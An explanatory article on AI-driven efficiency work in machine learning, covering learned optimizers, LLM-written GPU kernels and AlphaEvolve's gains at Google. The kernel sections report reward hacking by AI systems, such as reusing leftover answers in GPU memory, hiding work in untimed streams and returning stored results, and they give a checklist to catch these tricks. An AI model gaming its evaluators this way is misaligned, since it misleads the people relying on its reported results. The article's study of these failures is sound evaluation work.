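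Adam reached all four training targets and VeLO reached only one, even though VeLO had been trained to achieve low training loss. VeLO did better on the validation targets, which use data held back from training. Rezk and colleagues suggest that this was partly because it fitted the training data less closely, which can help on new data. They also found that the number of steps the user specifies affects the results enough to need tuning. When they specified 25% fewer steps, VeLO reached the training target for ad clicks but missed the one for molecules.

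These results conflict with the original paper, in which VeLO matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six MLCommons tasks. Rezk and colleagues think their Adam runs may have had a better learning-rate schedule. Four tasks are too few to resolve the conflict, but they weaken the case that VeLO justified the compute used to train it.

Training VeLO took about 2.9 million TPU-hours. If one run with VeLO replaced 15 one-hour runs to tune Adam, it would save 14 TPU-hours per task, and it would take roughly 200,000 tasks to save as much compute as the training used. If Adam's default settings worked just as well, VeLO would save nothing.

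### Lion: An update rule found by program search

Researchers can also search for a better update formula instead of training a network to compute the updates. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used an evolutionary search to do this in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. They started with 1,000 copies of AdamW, written as a short program. In each round, the search picked two programs at random, copied the better one, and added, deleted or changed one line of the copy. The new program then trained a small model, which took less than 20 minutes on one chip, and replaced the oldest program in the population.

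Many programs did well on the small models and badly on larger ones, so the researchers retested the best ones on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger. They simplified the winner partly by hand. The search cost about 3,000 TPU-days, around a fortieth of VeLO's chip time, though the types of chip may differ. The resulting optimizer, Lion, fits in two lines:

w ← w − α × (sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

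Here m is a moving average of the gradients, and λw is a small pull toward zero that AdamW also uses. The sign function keeps only the direction, so apart from this pull every weight moves by the same amount, α. With Lion, unlike VeLO, the engineer has to choose the schedule for α. Lion stores one moving average per weight where AdamW stores two, which in one case halved the number of chips needed to hold a model. Its steps were also usually 2 to 15% faster than AdamW's. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) noted similarities between Lion's updates and those of neural networks trained as optimizers, which may have learned something similar.

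Chen and colleagues reported that Lion reached the same accuracy as AdamW with up to five times less computation when pretraining image classifiers. It needed up to 2.3 times less for image generators and up to 2 times less for language models with up to 731 million weights. Language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens from a much larger collection of text, predicted text equally well with either optimizer, but scored slightly higher on average on other language tasks when trained with Lion.

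Google used Lion in production, including for the model that predicts clicks on its search ads. This makes Lion more successful in practice than the optimizers that trained themselves, but Lion can't improve its own formula. The changes to that formula came from random edits, which a better optimizer doesn't improve.

### What fair tuning does to the savings

An optimizer can look fast because the one it is compared with has poor settings. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) took a common AdamW setup, based on the recipe for GPT-3, and trained a model with 100 million weights up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate. Many papers had claimed a twofold speedup for a new optimizer, and several of them had used this setup for comparison.

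Wen and colleagues then compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. Separate tuning is important for Lion, which worked best with a weight decay (λ) of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. They also compared only finished runs, because the ranking of optimizers can change as the learning rate falls near the end of training.

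With this tuning, Lion did about as well as AdamW, needing at most 5% more data to reach the same loss. Its disadvantage grew with model size, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding of no improvement in their own larger language models. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, concludes that optimizers discovered on small models need especially careful testing across model sizes.

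The fastest optimizers in the comparison were Muon and others that treat the weights as whole matrices. On the smallest models, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much data to reach the same loss, so these optimizers saved up to 29% of the data. At 1.2 billion weights, AdamW needed only about 1.1 times as much, so the saving was about 9%. If each step also takes 4.6% longer, as Liu and colleagues measured for one version of Muon, the saving in time is only about 5%.

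Wen and colleagues predict from their results that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion weights. That is a long extrapolation, and the developers of Kimi K2, a far larger model, chose a variant of Muon. The ranking also depends on the setup. A parallel study by Semenov and colleagues found that two variants of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute that result mostly to the study's smaller batches.

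People designed all of these matrix-based optimizers. The search that found Lion could not have produced the more advanced ones because its 45 building blocks did not include the functions they need. The language-model agents that were rewriting optimizers and schedules by 2026 do not have this restriction.

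## December 2024 to 2025: Language models write GPU kernels, and some speedups prove false

Autotuners search among versions of a kernel that people or fixed rules defined in advance. A language model can rewrite the whole kernel and choose which operations it covers. This could be valuable because kernels written by experts take years to appear. FlashAttention, a kernel for the attention step of a Transformer (the standard design for language models), came out five years after the Transformer. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers then needed two more years to adapt it to Nvidia's H100.

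Kernel writing also looked like an ideal task for AI because a computer can check the results. *KernelBench*, a December 2024 post by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created the benchmark, described GPU programming as having "strong verification mechanisms". Over the next year, researchers found many ways for a wrong or slow kernel to pass as a fast one.

### How to make a kernel faster

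Most kernel optimizations reduce the time that the chip spends waiting for data. Fusion is the simplest, and one of the AI-written kernels printed in METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* is a good example. (METR is a research organization that measures what AI systems can do.) The task starts with a convolution, an operation common in image recognition. The program then subtracts a constant from every number in the result, subtracts a second constant, and applies a function called Mish:

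Mish(x) = x × tanh(log(1 + eˣ))

Suppose the convolution produces N numbers. PyTorch normally runs each of the three later steps as a separate kernel, which reads all N numbers from memory and writes N numbers back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a kernel that reads each number once, does all the arithmetic and writes the final result. It also adds the two constants together in advance, so only one subtraction remains. The table shows the minimum time an H100 would need to move the data if N were 100 million and each number took up four bytes.

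| Version | Reads | Writes | Time to move the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate kernels | 3N | 3N | 0.72 ms |
| Constants added first, two kernels | 2N | 2N | 0.48 ms |
| One fused kernel | N | N | 0.24 ms |

Fusion and the combined constant eliminate two thirds of the memory traffic. Half of that saving needs no new kernel, because any programmer could add the two constants in PyTorch. The whole task ran only 1.36 times faster because the model did not change the convolution. By the saving formula, making the three steps three times faster would produce that overall speedup if they had originally taken about 40% of the time.

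The kernel also uses a fast approximation of tanh that is almost exact for small inputs but gets worse for large ones. For a Mish input of 20, the kernel returns about 22.7 instead of 20. The benchmark's inputs were evidently too small to reveal this error.

A second technique, tiling, lets a kernel use each number many times while that number is in fast memory. A tiled kernel can also load the next block while it calculates with the current one. If loading a block takes 3 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 4, overlapping them cuts the time per block from 7 microseconds to 4.

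Lower precision speeds up both loading numbers and multiplying them. A 16-bit number takes half as long to load as a 32-bit one, and Nvidia's GPUs have circuits, called Tensor Cores, that multiply matrices of low-precision numbers quickly. PyTorch can also use these circuits for 32-bit matrices, in a mode called TF32 that rounds the numbers first. This makes large matrix multiplications up to eight times faster, according to *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Any kernel can gain speed this way, so a comparison between kernels is fair only if both use the same precision.

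### KernelBench

KernelBench contains 250 tasks: 100 single operations (such as a matrix multiplication), 100 short sequences of operations that a programmer could fuse, and 50 complete networks. For each task, the model receives a PyTorch program and the exact size of its inputs, and writes a replacement that can include its own kernels. The evaluator runs both programs on five random inputs. In the original version, it accepted the replacement if the outputs matched to within 0.01. It then timed both programs repeatedly and divided the PyTorch program's running time by the replacement's.

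Ouyang and colleagues combine correctness and speed in one score:

fastₚ = (tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) ÷ (all tasks)

The metric fast₀ is the share of kernels that are correct at any speed, and fast₁ is the share that are also faster than the baseline. The main baseline is PyTorch's eager mode, which runs operations one at a time without fusing them. The second baseline is torch.compile, which fuses many of them automatically.

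At first, even DeepSeek-R1, one of the two best models, beat eager mode on only 12% of the single operations, 36% of the sequences and 2% of the complete networks. The researchers suggest this was because models had seen too little code in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs, which makes up only 0.073% of a popular collection of training code. When R1 could use error messages and timings to revise its kernels over ten rounds, the three figures rose to 43%, 72% and 18%.

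One of the most impressive results was a kernel that ran 13 times faster than PyTorch at multiplying a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. The PyTorch program built the full diagonal matrix and did an ordinary multiplication, while the model's kernel only rescaled each row of the other matrix. The kernel was correct, but an engineer could have got most of the speedup by changing one line of the PyTorch program. Later systems had reported speedups of more than 50 times on the same task.

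### METR's study

METR suspected that the first KernelBench results understated what models could do, because the researchers had spent less than $1 per task. In February 2025 it published results from a more elaborate agent. The agent makes eight attempts at a time, and whenever one finishes, it starts another from an earlier attempt chosen based on speed. Most models got 300 attempts per task, costing up to $35 per agent.

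First, METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks. Some had outputs so close to zero that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer. In others the output barely depended on the input, so a kernel could return a stored result. One example is the average of a softmax, which is always 1/n because a softmax turns a list of n numbers into shares that add up to 1. METR then added 14 harder tasks based on recent models, including the language model DeepSeek-V3 and a video generator.

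OpenAI's o3-mini achieved an average speedup of 1.81, which cut the typical running time by about 45%. Choosing the best kernel from any model for each task raised the average to 2.01. The kernels from the original KernelBench study averaged only 1.05 on the same measure. These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large speedups. If every attempt at a task was slower than the original program, METR counted the speedup as 1, which is reasonable because a user could keep the original.

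The search paid for itself if the original program would otherwise have run for more than 27 hours on an H100. Hiring an engineer to write a kernel often costs thousands of dollars, so AI-written kernels could be worthwhile for small projects that would never hire one.

The results mean much less for large AI companies. The agents started with simple PyTorch code running on one GPU, while METR estimates that a leading company spends about five engineer-years optimizing inference for each model design. The agents never wrote anything as sophisticated as FlashAttention 2, and they failed to adapt it to new requirements when METR asked them to.

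### Why faster inference doesn't mean faster training

All the tasks in METR's study measured inference. A kernel that computes only the forward pass can't be used for training until someone writes a matching kernel for the gradients.

In the 16-GPU training step described earlier, the forward pass took 30% of the time. Speeding up only the forward pass by a factor of 1.81 would shorten the step by about 14%, compared with 45% if the whole step sped up by that factor. Even 14% is optimistic, because a serious training program already uses much better kernels than METR's starting code.

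Fusion is also harder in training. A fused kernel saves time by not writing intermediate results to memory, but the backward pass needs some of those results from the forward pass. A training kernel has to either store them or calculate them again, which takes time. When Sakana AI, a Japanese company, later tested AI-written kernels for both passes, the forward kernels ran up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch's, and the backward kernels had smaller speedups.

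### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI published its first system six days after METR's study. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe how it works:

1. A language model rewrites the PyTorch program as a plain function and translates it into CUDA, using error messages to correct its mistakes.
2. The system shows several models up to five working kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for better ones. It tests the new kernels and repeats the process.
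3. It saves successful kernels in an archive and uses them as examples for related tasks.

The company advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times, while the median speedup in the report was 1.34 across all 250 tasks. Of the 250 kernels, 186 were at least as fast as PyTorch's eager mode, and their median speedup was 1.52. On complete networks, the typical kernel was slower than torch.compile. But the report also listed speedups of 50 or more for a few operations, and described the 17,000 kernels in its public archive as "verified".

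Outsiders who tested the kernels could not reproduce some of the speedups, and one found that the system had tricked the evaluator. The company admitted this within four days. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), it said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

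This is reward hacking, meaning that a system scores well on a test without doing what the test's designers wanted. The statement does not describe the exploit in detail, but it was probably one that Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists as common. The evaluator runs the original program, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. The new kernel then allocates memory for its output and gets the same region, which still holds that answer. If the kernel does nothing, the evaluator finds the correct answer there and records an extremely short running time. METR had checked the fastest results by hand and removed a kernel that benefited from this, whether by accident or design.

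In September 2025 the company's researchers published a stricter benchmark and a revised system. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, report that the new system's average speedup was 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 times after they excluded nearly 90 tasks they considered flawed. The excluded tasks included the double subtraction task and the diagonal matrix task, on which their kernel had been 51 times faster than PyTorch.

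The largest speedup they discuss, 124 times, came from a task that applies softmax to a single number. The result is always 1, so the final output is the same for every input. The kernel's code contains the loops for a compute-heavy convolution but never uses their result, so the compiler can delete them. Unlike a kernel that copies an old answer from memory, this one is correct, but its speedup is worthless because no one would need to run such a program.

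The figure of 1.49 may be somewhat too low. A language model flagged most of the excluded tasks for having inefficient baselines. KernelBench's developers kept some of the operations that METR had objected to, because similar ones occur in real models.

Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, covered the affair in February. Clark still expected AI-written kernels to make training cheaper, and the savings to compound as smarter systems designed better kernels. Sakana's project offered no evidence on either point. Its kernels had no backward pass, and the models that wrote them came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which gained nothing from the work.

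### CUDA-L1: What a few outliers do to an average

Sakana AI and METR used existing models, while *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained one specifically to write fast kernels. The model first learned from working kernels written by other models, then from correct kernels it had written itself. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, its prompt contained two earlier kernels with their speedups. The model had to explain why one was faster before writing a new kernel, and its reward was the new kernel's speedup.

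Rewarding speed made reward hacking much worse. KernelBench timed only the GPU's main stream, a queue of operations that the GPU runs in order. The model learned to put its work into additional streams, so the timer stopped before the work finished. In an early version, 82 of the 250 kernels did this, and the average speedup appeared to be 18-fold. Other programs returned an object that calculated nothing until the evaluator read its contents, after the timer had stopped. Some reduced the size of the task, or saved old results and reused them.

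Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every stream, tested each kernel on 1,000 random inputs instead of five, and had a second model inspect suspiciously large improvements. They also capped the reward so that a single very large speedup could not dominate the training.

With these changes, the average speedup on an Nvidia A100 was 3.12 and the median was 1.42. A quarter of the kernels had speedups of 1.17 or less, and three quarters had 2.25 or less, so most were well below the average. The fastest kernel ran 120 times faster than the baseline, and without it the average would fall to 2.65. The diagonal matrix appears here too, with a speedup of 64.

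A median of 1.42 means that the typical kernel's running time fell by 30%, still a substantial gain over eager mode. But neither the average nor the median shows how much time a whole program would save. Suppose one kernel goes from 10 milliseconds to 8, a speedup of 1.25, and another from 0.1 milliseconds to 0.001, a speedup of 100. The average speedup is about 51 and METR's geometric mean would be about 11, but the two kernels together run only 1.26 times faster.

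CUDA-L1 improved by learning from its own kernels. But Li and colleagues do not report using those kernels to speed up its training, so the gains were not self-applied.

### A checklist for credible speedups

Reward hacking in speed tests continued after these fixes, and it extends beyond kernels. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that leading models exploited the evaluator in GSO, a benchmark based on realistic software optimization.

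Better tests can turn an apparent speedup into a slowdown. In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on KernelBench. The best of them, GPT-5.5, had an average speedup of 1.43 under the usual rules, but only 0.88 with a faster baseline and hidden test inputs. The models had five tries per task and could not test or revise their kernels, so the result says little about agents that can. It does show how much the rules matter. A credible claim should pass six checks:

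1. **Compare the kernel with the best code already available.** On complete networks, CUDA-L1's median speedup was 1.94 over eager mode but only 1.13 over torch.compile in a mode that reduces the overhead of starting kernels.

2. **Test it on varied inputs.** GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, that returned its input unchanged. It passed because all the test inputs were positive, and it appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted typical errors in nine kernels, and tests with varied inputs caught all nine without rejecting any of 15 correct ones. The permitted error also has to suit the size of the outputs. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes tasks with outputs so small that a kernel could pass by returning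 only zeros.

3. **Use the same precision on both sides.** On sequences of operations, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.67 to 0.88 when Zhang and colleagues switched on TF32 for the PyTorch baseline.

4. **Time all of the work, on a task large enough to measure.** KernelBench's original ReLU task took 0.013 milliseconds, so the time needed to start the kernel could hide differences between good and bad code. The developers made it about 530 times longer. They also recommend comparing results with the hardware's limits. An H100 needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers, so any shorter time must be an error or a trick.

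5. **Include the backward pass if the claim is about training.** The gradients need their own correctness tests, and the timing should include any extra work in the forward pass to store intermediate results.

6. **Measure a real training run.** This shows how much time the kernel saves once it has to share the chip with everything else, and whether small numerical errors build up over thousands of steps. The model should reach the same loss as before, in less total time. None of the 2025 kernel studies by METR, Sakana AI and the CUDA-L1 team included such a test, but Google DeepMind reported an end-to-end saving for the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved.

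## May 2025: AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on May 14, 2025. The system cut Gemini's training time by 1% by finding a better tiling rule, the code that chooses the block sizes for a matrix multiplication. Google also used AlphaEvolve on the assignment of jobs to machines, a circuit in its TPUs and an attention kernel, but these had less to do with training.

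### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary coding agent in which a language model repeatedly edits programs and an automatic evaluator selects which versions to keep. The search that found the Lion optimizer worked in much the same way, but it edited programs at random. A language model can make the kind of change an experienced programmer would try, so a larger share of its edits is worth testing.

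Google DeepMind's earlier agent, FunSearch (2023), could edit only one Python function of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of attempts by the language model, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of attempts, so each test can use much more computing. Google DeepMind considers about 100 hours of computing per candidate program feasible, and the tests can run on TPUs.

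An engineer provides a starting program, with comments that mark which parts AlphaEvolve may change, and an evaluator that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be crude as long as it runs. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a program from its database to improve, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions and any background material the engineer has added. A language model can also write extra instructions, which AlphaEvolve improves over time in the same way as the programs.
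3. A Gemini model proposes edits, each consisting of an exact piece of the current code and its replacement. Google DeepMind used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program. It can start with small, quick tests and save the harder ones for programs that pass.
5. AlphaEvolve stores promising programs in the database with their scores.

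AlphaEvolve runs many of these cycles at the same time. If it always picked the program with the highest score, it would soon be testing small variations on one idea. To keep the programs varied, its database borrows from two older methods. One divides the programs into "islands", populations that evolve mostly separately. The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into categories and keeps the best in each. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which describes a later use of the system, mentions program length and code complexity as properties that help maintain this variety. A short program can then stay in the database alongside a faster, longer one, and may be a better starting point for new programs.

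Google DeepMind's most detailed example is a search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, the problem AlphaTensor had worked on. The starting program searched by gradient descent with the Adam optimizer. Over 15 edits, AlphaEvolve replaced Adam with AdamW, added random noise, and added a penalty for numbers that were not close to a whole or half number, among other changes.

AlphaEvolve developed programs that found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. This is a mathematical advance but not a practical one for training, which uses real numbers. The method also works for real matrices, but its steps involve complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers generally takes at least three real multiplications.

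### The ablations

The researchers tested which parts of AlphaEvolve matter by removing them one at a time, an experiment called an ablation. They did this on two mathematical tasks: the search for matrix multiplication methods and the kissing number problem, which is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping.

They tested five reduced versions of AlphaEvolve on the matrix task:

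- one without evolution, which gave the model the same starting program every time
- one without background material in the prompt
- one without the extra instructions written by a language model
- one that could edit only the loss function, not the whole file
- one that used a single small language model

They tested only the first two on the kissing number problem. The full system did better than every reduced version, averaged over three runs.

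The result for the small language model matters most for self-improvement because it suggests that AlphaEvolve gets better as Gemini does, which a closed loop would require. But it comes from one mathematical task, and the difference between a small model and a mixture that includes a much stronger one is far larger than any improvement in Gemini that a 1% saving in training time could produce.

Google DeepMind did not run these ablations on kernels. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) provides some evidence from a later Google agent that writes whole TPU kernels with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without feedback, the model produced a correct kernel for only 10 of 50 tasks, even with 100 separate attempts at each. The agent, which received compiler errors, test results and detailed timings over five rounds, solved 48 in a typical run. It also had access to documentation, so feedback may not explain the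 whole difference.

The benefit of selection is less clear. Wang and colleagues tried a version that kept the three fastest kernels at each stage and built on those. Its average speedup was 1.48, compared with 1.62 for taking the best kernel from five independent runs. The independent runs had more rounds to develop each idea, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, but it suggests that keeping only the fastest kernels at each stage can end a promising line of work too early. AlphaEvolve's islands and categories are meant to prevent that.

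### A tiling rule for every shape

Google's engineers write some of Gemini's most important kernels by hand in Pallas, an extension of Google's programming framework JAX. One of these kernels multiplies two matrices, and it needs a block size for each of three dimensions: the rows of the first matrix, the columns of the second, and the dimension the two matrices share. The best block sizes depend on the matrices' shapes.

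A simplified example shows why. Suppose the kernel uses square blocks and fills an incomplete last block with zeros. With blocks of side 512, a matrix with 1,000 rows needs two blocks, or 1,024 rows of work. A matrix with 1,100 rows needs three, or 1,536 rows, and more than a quarter of that work is wasted on zeros. Blocks of side 384 would waste less, since three of them cover 1,152 rows. But on a TPU v5e, blocks that small do only 192 calculations per byte, and the chip is fully used only at 240 or more, so each row takes 1.25 times as long. The table gives the total time in units of one row at full speed, assuming the other dimensions divide evenly into blocks.

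| Rows in the matrix | Time with blocks of 512 | Time with blocks of 384 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,024 | 1,440 |
| 1,100 | 1,536 | 1,440 |

Adding 100 rows changes which block size is faster. In a real kernel, the best block size also depends on how much fast memory the surrounding operations need, which operations share the kernel, and how the compiler works.

Engineers usually choose block sizes in one of two ways. They can use an autotuner, which times many block sizes for each shape. But it has to run again whenever the shape changes, for example when a researcher tries a wider layer, and this interrupts the research. Or they can write a rule, a short function that takes any shape and immediately returns block sizes. A good rule makes retuning unnecessary, but it is hard to write because it has to account for all these details at once.

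Google DeepMind had AlphaEvolve write the rule. Google automatically collected the shapes the kernel's users were working with and split them in half. AlphaEvolve used one half for its search. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs with the block sizes that each candidate rule gave. The researchers held back the other half to check that the final rule worked on shapes it had not been tuned for. Without this check, AlphaEvolve could have written a rule that only listed the best sizes for the shapes in the search. Both halves came from the same users, though, so the test doesn't measure how well the rule would work for a future model with very different layers.

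With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule Google's experts had written, and Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%. Google put the new rule into production. Google DeepMind did not say whether the average covers all the shapes or only those held back, or whether it gives more weight to the shapes that take the most time.

This task left little room for the reward hacking that spoiled many results on KernelBench. AlphaEvolve could change the block sizes but not the arithmetic, so it couldn't gain speed by skipping work or returning a stored answer. It was also compared with a rule that experts had tuned for production, which is a harder baseline to beat than plain PyTorch code.

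Google DeepMind says that this setup keeps the kernel correct "by construction". The mathematics does stay correct, but the rounding can change, which is why some teams at Google decline to use compiler autotuning. The researchers did not publish a comparison of Gemini's loss under the old and new rules, although Google would presumably not have kept a rule that made its models worse.

### What the 1% implies

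Google DeepMind did not publish the kernel's share of Gemini's training time, but the saving formula gives an estimate:

f = 0.01 ÷ (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053

So the affected kernels probably took about 5% of the run, though this is a rough inference. If the reported 1% was rounded from a figure between 0.5% and 1.5%, the share could be from 3% to 8%. If "23% faster" means that the running time fell by 23%, the estimate drops to 4.3%. The formula also assumes that the kernels did not overlap with communication. If they did, their share would have to be larger to produce the same 1%.

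Matrix multiplication took about 60% of the time in profiles of other models. If Gemini is at all similar, this kernel handled only a small part of its matrix multiplication. A rule for the rest could in principle save much more, but the other kernels may already have been closer to the hardware's limit.

By the same estimate, even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would save only about 5% of the original run's time. A second speedup of 23% would save about 0.8% of the already shortened run.

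A saving of 1% is valuable at Gemini's scale. On a hypothetical run with 10,000 TPUs for 100 days, it would save one day, or 240,000 TPU-hours. Google DeepMind did not report how much computing the search used. If AlphaEvolve tested 5,000 rules and each test took a full TPU-hour, which is probably more than timing a kernel needs, the tests would use about 2% of what the rule saved on that single run. This estimate excludes the computing used by the language model.

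The saving was smaller than the estimates for Google's compiler autotuner. What was new was that Gemini models found the improvement and Google then used it to train Gemini, which makes it a self-applied gain. Google DeepMind did not name the Gemini versions that benefited, but they must have come after the 2.0 models that proposed the edits, or at least have still been in training.

### Placing jobs on machines

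Google's cluster manager, Borg, decides which machine runs each job. If a machine runs out of memory while many of its processor cores are idle, no other job can use those cores. Engineers call such resources stranded. Borg first finds the machines that have room for a job, then ranks them, partly by a score.

An early version of AlphaEvolve started from the scoring rule that Google was already using and arrived at this one:

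score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine whose score is highest, meaning closest to zero. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory, and two machines have room for it.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free cores | 8 | 5 |
| Free memory | 32 GB | 64 GB |
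| c | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| m | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Score | −3.00 | −4.56 |
| Left after placing the job | 4 cores, 16 GB | 1 core, 48 GB |

Borg would choose machine A, which then has exactly enough room for a second identical job. On machine B, the job would leave 48 GB of memory that only jobs needing very little processing could use. The terms m/c and c/m account for most of the difference. Their sum is 2 when the job takes equal shares of both resources, and more when the shares are unequal. The terms c and m favor machines with more free capacity, so Borg chooses the emptier of two equally balanced machines.

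AlphaEvolve tested its candidates in a simulator, using past records of the jobs and machines in Google's data centers. The researchers then tested the rule on more recent records that the search had not used, and Google deployed it across its fleet. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results, and the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year. The researchers had also considered deep reinforcement learning, but AlphaEvolve's rule performed better, and engineers can read and debug a formula this short. A bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't put a job on a machine that couldn't run it, because Borg had already ruled those machines out.

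The rule affects training only indirectly, by making room for more jobs, some of which may be part of AI development. The formula includes processor capacity and memory but not TPUs, and Google DeepMind did not say how much of the recovered capacity went to AI. The rule may be worth more to Google than the faster kernel, because it applies to the whole fleet, not just to Gemini.

### A TPU circuit

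AlphaChip had arranged the components of TPUs without changing what they did. Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve the task of rewriting an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices, to make the circuit smaller and reduce its power use without changing its results. Engineers describe such circuits in Verilog, a hardware design language, and software tools turn the description into a detailed layout of logic gates.

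The engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found and removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked that the new version was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming TPU.

The design tools that Google used later in the process also found this improvement independently, so the finished chip would probably have had the same saving without AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve helped by finding it earlier, in code that engineers can read. A smaller or more efficient circuit can make training cheaper because a designer can use the spare area or power for more computation. Google DeepMind reported no figure for area, power or training time.

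### FlashAttention

In the last of the four tasks, AlphaEvolve worked on the attention kernel FlashAttention. It edited the code that Google's XLA compiler had produced from the kernel as an intermediate step between the engineers' program and the final instructions for the chip. People rarely change this code by hand, because its format is meant for debugging and the compiler has already optimized it.

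The kernel became 32% faster, and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs became 15% faster. During the search, the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input, a much stricter check than that of the original KernelBench, which used five random inputs.

This result sped up inference and did not shorten any training run. AlphaEvolve optimized one configuration, with no backward pass, for a model that Google runs on GPUs. The speedup applies only to that configuration, whereas the tiling rule works for any shape. Google DeepMind suggests that compilers could incorporate such improvements, or eventually use AlphaEvolve, which would extend the benefit to many more programs.

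### Moderate gains and saved engineering time

Google DeepMind's researchers write that AlphaEvolve can make its own infrastructure and future Gemini models more efficient, but that "the gains are moderate" and feedback takes months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve. An improved kernel has to go into production, and Google then has to train a new Gemini model with it before that model can propose edits.

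In May 2025, the researchers also proposed, as future work, a second way for AlphaEvolve to improve later models. With enough computing power, AlphaEvolve finds better programs than its Gemini models would find on their own, and Google could train the next models to produce programs of that quality directly. This would make the models more capable rather than reduce the cost of training them.

AlphaEvolve is limited mainly by its need for an automatic evaluator. Timing a kernel takes little computing, and a simulator can test a job-placement rule on old records. A new optimizer or network design is harder to evaluate because testing it requires training a model. AlphaEvolve can do this for small models, but 100 hours of computing is a tiny fraction of a large training run, and designs that do better on small models often lose their advantage on larger ones. This may be why all four infrastructure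 results reduce the resources that fixed computations use, rather than the amount of computation a model needs to learn.

AlphaEvolve also saved engineers' time, but Google DeepMind published two different estimates of how much. In its announcement, the company wrote that AlphaEvolve replaced weeks of expert work. In the paper, dated two days later, it put the original effort at several months. If the automated version took three days, it would be 7 times faster than three weeks of work and about 30 times faster than three months. The two estimates may refer to different kernels or different parts of the job, but Google DeepMind doesn't explain the difference in either document.

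It is also unclear whether either estimate includes the time spent collecting the shapes and building the evaluator, which can be long. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out how to specify their problems so that the system would produce valid solutions. They had to discover unstated requirements and adjust the scoring as results came in. Google DeepMind, by contrast, said it had set up most of its own mathematical experiments within hours. Kernel engineers have an easier task than mathematicians in one respect, since running time is an obvious score. They can also reuse the evaluator for the next chip.

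### Google's reports in 2026

In a follow-up post of May 7, 2026, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Google DeepMind also said that AlphaEvolve had taken two days to find better cache replacement policies, the rules for what to discard when a store of frequently used data is full. Earlier work by people had taken months. These examples suggest that Google now uses AlphaEvolve more widely, but the post does not link either one to shorter training time.

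Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, said in the post that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit so "counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. Dean did not say whether this was the circuit from 2025. His description is hard to reconcile with that circuit, because the change in the earlier paper simply removed unneeded bits, and ordinary design tools also found it. If the circuit is new, AlphaEvolve's contribution to TPU design has grown. Google gave no figures for the circuit's efficiency or its effect on training.

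The largest training speedups in the post come from other companies. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest Transformer models, doubling the model's training speed and improving its quality. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug and materials research, reported a speedup of about four times in training and running networks that predict the forces between atoms. Doubling the speed of a whole training run halves its time, which is 50 times the relative saving for Gemini.

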